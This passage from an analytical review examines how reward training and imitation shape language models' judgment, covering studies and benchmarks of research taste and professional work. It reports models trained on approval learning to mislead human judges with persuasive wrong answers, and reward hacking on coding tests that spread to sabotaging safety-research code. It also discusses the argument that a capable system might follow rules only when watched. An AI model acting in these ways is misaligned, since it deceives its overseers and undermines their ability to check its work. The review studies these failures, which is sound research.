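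| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. On the reading task, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. The trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and its wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the original's failed the judges' checks. The judges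 spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become less careful.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the fault lay in what the reward measured, not in reinforcement learning itself. The result fits Silver and Sutton's expectation that models rewarded by raters stop improving where raters can no longer recognise better work. Judges with more time might have caught more errors, but the researchers didn't test this.

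### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Automatic checks have loopholes too. Wen and colleagues describe a program from 2016 that learned to play a boat game by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. Exploits like this are called *reward hacking*, and they seem harmless when they affect only a game.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, including by sabotaging code for safety research. Researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reward on tasks where cheating worked. Ordinary RLHF afterwards improved its behaviour in chat but left problems in its work as an agent. When researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour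 largely disappeared.

Permission to cheat changed neither the reward nor the cheating, so it must have changed what else the model learned from them. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing during pretraining that people who knowingly cheat tend to do other bad things, unlike people who bend the rules of a game with everyone's consent.

Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI system can achieve impressive things in two main ways, by copying skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about a goal. A system that copies people stays roughly within the range of human behaviour and keeps human scruples, whereas a system that searches has only the scruples its reward supplies. A penalty for lying may teach it only to avoid getting caught. On this view, today's models are mostly decent because most of their ability comes from imitation, and they would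 become ruthless if most of it came from reward.

Critics of the argument note that people learn from consequences and are mostly not ruthless. Defenders answer that evolution gave people unusual rewards, such as an innate concern for friends, and that nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for a machine. Critics also reply that developers can penalise deception, with other AI systems helping to detect it. If cheating rarely raises a model's reward and getting caught greatly lowers it, the model gets more reward by following the rules. Defenders respond that a capable enough system could get the same reward by following the rules only when somebody might be watching.

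Anthropic's experiment supports the argument in one respect, because rewarding cheating did damage far beyond the rewarded tasks. But giving the model permission to cheat changed the result, which should not have happened if the model only pursued its score. What it learned from reward still depended on what it had absorbed from human text. Behaviour within the human range is not always safe either, since that range includes flattery.

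### How far the starting model still matters

The argument about ruthlessness assumes that enough reward training dilutes what a model learned from imitation. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tracked part of this process using a psychological theory of politeness. In each scenario, someone asks an expert about a cake, a poem or a talk. The model is told how many stars the expert would give it and picks what the expert would say, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model put on being informative, on being kind, and on how the speaker comes across.

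Researchers trained two models, Qwen and Llama, on two sets of feedback with two methods, PPO and DPO. The models shifted most in the first quarter of training. Those trained on feedback that stressed harmlessness put more weight on kindness than those trained on feedback that stressed truthfulness and following instructions. But training on the same feedback did not make the two models alike, and Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did in every version.

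The makers of both models had already fine-tuned them, so the lasting difference may not come from pretraining. Training also made only one pass through the feedback, too little to show what very long reward training would do. Murthy and colleagues also cite Christian and colleagues (2026), who trace biases in reward models to the pretrained models underlying them. If they are right, imitation can influence the outcome through both the model that writes the answers and the model that scores them.

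### Poor judgment or the wrong target

Most of these failures seem to come from models learning to meet the wrong standard. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed what was rewarded and kept the training method. Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when they were rewarded for correctness instead of approval, and the selection that increased sycophancy on some of Shapira and colleagues' questions reduced it on others. Choosing arguments that survive a sceptical reader's inspection takes skill, so these models had gained judgment in the sense of choosing outputs the scorer rates higher, but not in the sense of evaluating outputs for reasons that hold beyond the training signal.

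"Good judgment of the wrong target" is too generous a description of some of the cases. The models that Yao and colleagues challenged had given the right answer moments earlier, so they didn't lack the knowledge. But when the user named an alternative, most of them gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as doubtful ones. That looks more like a fixed habit of yielding than skill at judging what the user would approve of. In over-optimisation, the reward model misjudges quality, and the policy can drift towards the overrated answers without any understanding of quality.

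It is also unclear whether a model that defends a wrong answer can tell that the answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues trained a detector on the internal states of their models, and it did little better than chance at finding the incorrect programs. The detector may have been too weak, or the internal states may have contained no sign of the errors. Researchers could help separate these possibilities by showing the trained model its own persuasive wrong answers in a new conversation, attributing them to someone else, and rewarding it only for marking them accurately. If it soon caught errors that the original model could also catch, its judgment had survived and training had put it to another use. If it needed as much practice as a model that had never been able to mark such work, it probably had little judgment to begin with.

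## How released models judge in research and professional work

Researchers usually isolate the effect of reward by changing one part of the training at a time in small models. Released models are much larger, and their developers have trained them by both imitation and reward, often in several rounds. Tests of released models show how well they do work that calls for judgment, but not which kind of training is responsible.

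### Choosing experiments

Much of a machine-learning researcher's skill lies in deciding what to try next, because every experiment uses expensive computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing pretraining data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports a score. The first model then proposes another experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. Because the second model does all the coding, the first can't score higher just by being a better programmer.

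Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed to reach it

The comparison uses the final score of the model or the expert, whichever did worse. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert had after 40, its multiplier is 2. If the expert takes 4 hours to reach the score the model had after 40, the multiplier is 0.1. Because the multiplier doesn't count anything a model achieves beyond the expert's final score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an older one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human units.

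Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's result is an average of six attempts per problem, while the experts' is the best of at least two, so if anything the comparison favours the experts. The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has not started improving faster in the same way, so the recent change is mostly that models reach good results sooner.

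Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the problems may not have required invention. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% altered a published part.

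### Comparing research proposals

It may take years to learn whether a whole project was worth doing, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion as the standard in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

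At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, researchers' strongly confident judgments matched those of other researchers 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would make the same choice on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs.

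The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice 60% of the time. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times in 20, and if 19 models guessed independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one reached 60%. Fable 5's result is probably not pure luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that of three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

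Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for, and Fable 5 made mistakes more often when both proposals in a pair answered the same one. It chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The models seem to have applied a consistent standard that was wrong for the task. Training a model to follow users' requests, whether by demonstration or by reward, could easily produce this habit.

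Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Training with reward has reduced this fault in models made specifically to judge. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier choices, the models often looked for techniques that a particular researcher liked. This can help predict a rater's choices without helping to assess a proposal.

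The test may be unusually hard for models because of how the proposals were selected. Opus 4.6 wrote many more proposals than the researchers saw, and model graders selected the ones they rated best over several rounds. This removed the proposals that looked weak to the graders, so the remaining differences in quality are more likely to be ones that models miss. A model could do better on an ordinary mixture of good and bad proposals.

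### Why the two tests give different answers

The best model beats the human standard on one test and falls well short of it on the other. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| What the model chooses | The next experiment | The better of two written proposals |
| Feedback during the task | A score after most experiments | None |
| Standard of success | A measured result | A confident researcher's preference |
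| Best model | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | 60%, against an estimated 77% for researchers |

A model in TasteVal can start with poor ideas and still do well if it notices which ones raise the score. To find out how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scores from four of the problems and told the models only that a hidden measure existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the size of the drop is uncertain. The experts had worked with scores, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would do against experts who also had no scores.

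The models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding what to measure takes judgment, and the newer model was better at it.

Models can also assess an experiment to some extent before running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between the accuracy of that forecast and the highest accuracy that random variation between runs would allow.

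TASTE also requires a different kind of assessment from TasteVal. A researcher comparing proposals has to weigh a project's importance against its novelty and its chance of working. About a fifth of the researchers' disagreements came from weighing these differently, and nearly a quarter came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise. In TasteVal, somebody else has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as success. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking problems in their definition of research taste, but they don't test that part.

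The labels in TASTE are also less reliable than a measured score. Another 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

But unreliable labels probably don't explain most of the gap between models and people. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and researchers all pick it equally often and make their mistakes independently. To agree with each other 77% of the time, each would have to be right about 87% of the time. A model that matched 60% of their labels would then be right on about 64% of the pairs. Correcting for the errors in the labels widens the gap from 17 percentage points to about 23.

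### Professional work

Most professional work has neither a running score nor a choice between two finished options. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks it does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

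The next round covered six recent models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

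Models relied less on first attempts in TasteVal, where 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours. This may be because models keep revising when they can see from a number that a revision helped, but stop early when they have to decide for themselves. A preference for their own output would make them stop even earlier, because a model that overrates its draft has little reason to write another. Models also accept wrong answers more often when those answers resemble their own, so this preference may come partly from failing to notice shared mistakes.

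Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on real work done at Epoch, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. RLVR also needs tasks that are easy to grade. Two models can therefore do equally well on questions with checkable answers but differ greatly on work where someone has to decide what a good result looks like.

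The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar imbalance in GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calling the model very intelligent but lacking in wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, and is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but one would expect it from a model trained heavily against automatic graders. It would also help explain why the model does so much better on benchmarks than at Epoch's work.

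### A proof with a new construction

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence that models can produce ideas no one had written down. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and it became one of the central open problems in the theory of computation.

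The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every point in a network needs a colour, and every link has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, finding it is easy, because the colour of one point determines its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours', and so on. The conjecture says that the task becomes very hard once a few rules have to be broken. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to distinguish a network where 99% of the rules can be satisfied from one where only 1% can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

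The result settles how well fast programs can do on many practical problems. One is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. Since the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, a mathematician needs a construction that turns every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. Scott Aaronson reports in his October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

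If she is right, language models are not limited to repeating or lightly rearranging human text. The proof arguably combines known steps of reasoning, but so does nearly every human proof. The result does not refute Sutton's argument about goals, because he made an exception for mathematics.

Finding the proof also required judgment, in the sense of choosing better outputs. Lean can reject a false step, but it can't identify which constructions are worth pursuing, and a long proof has far too many possible beginnings for a system to find the right one by trying them at random. Something in OpenAI's system must therefore have favoured promising ideas before the proof was complete. Human mathematicians had already identified the conjecture as worth proving, so the result is little evidence of whether the system could have chosen such a problem itself.

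Either reward or imitation could explain the new construction. Reward can reinforce a correct proof that appears in no corpus. A model trained only to predict text also assigns some probability to sentences nobody has written, and if it has learned existing mathematics well enough, it might have a realistic chance of producing a new construction. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how likely the base model was to find the construction, or its main steps, with the same search and the same proof checker.

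### Pretraining improved at the same time

OpenAI's base models also became much better at predicting text in 2026. In November the company published the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

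*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 40% to about 47%. This difference looks small, but over a passage of 100 tokens it makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

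Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as confirmation that pretraining is still improving. This undermines a simple argument for reward, that pretraining had stalled and so any new ability must have come from the later stages. The timing also makes TasteVal harder to interpret, because Jaffe and Sherburn date the acceleration in choosing experiments to December 2025, about two months before the change that Cotra and colleagues found. The best model on TasteVal is Anthropic's and the loss record is OpenAI's, so the closeness of the dates doesn't show that one change caused the other. But it does mean that developers' greater use of reward isn't enough reason to credit reward with the recent gains.

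Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He can see more of the evidence than outsiders can, though he is also arguing that developers should adopt the predictor's loss as a shared measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that it is a good candidate for one such measure.

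Even if Pachocki is right, harnessing an ability could include learning when to use it, which is a large part of judgment. Lower loss also hasn't produced every kind of judgment. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is part of OpenAI's record, scored below chance on TASTE and well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Nor does the record measure the influence of human writing alone, because pretraining text can include the output of reward-trained models.

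Developers disclose too little to show how much each stage of training contributes to a model's judgment. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A more useful disclosure would give one base model's scores on tests such as TasteVal after a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, and again after full reward training. Repeating this for several generations of models would show whether judgment improved as pretraining loss fell, before any new reward training, or mainly during reward training.
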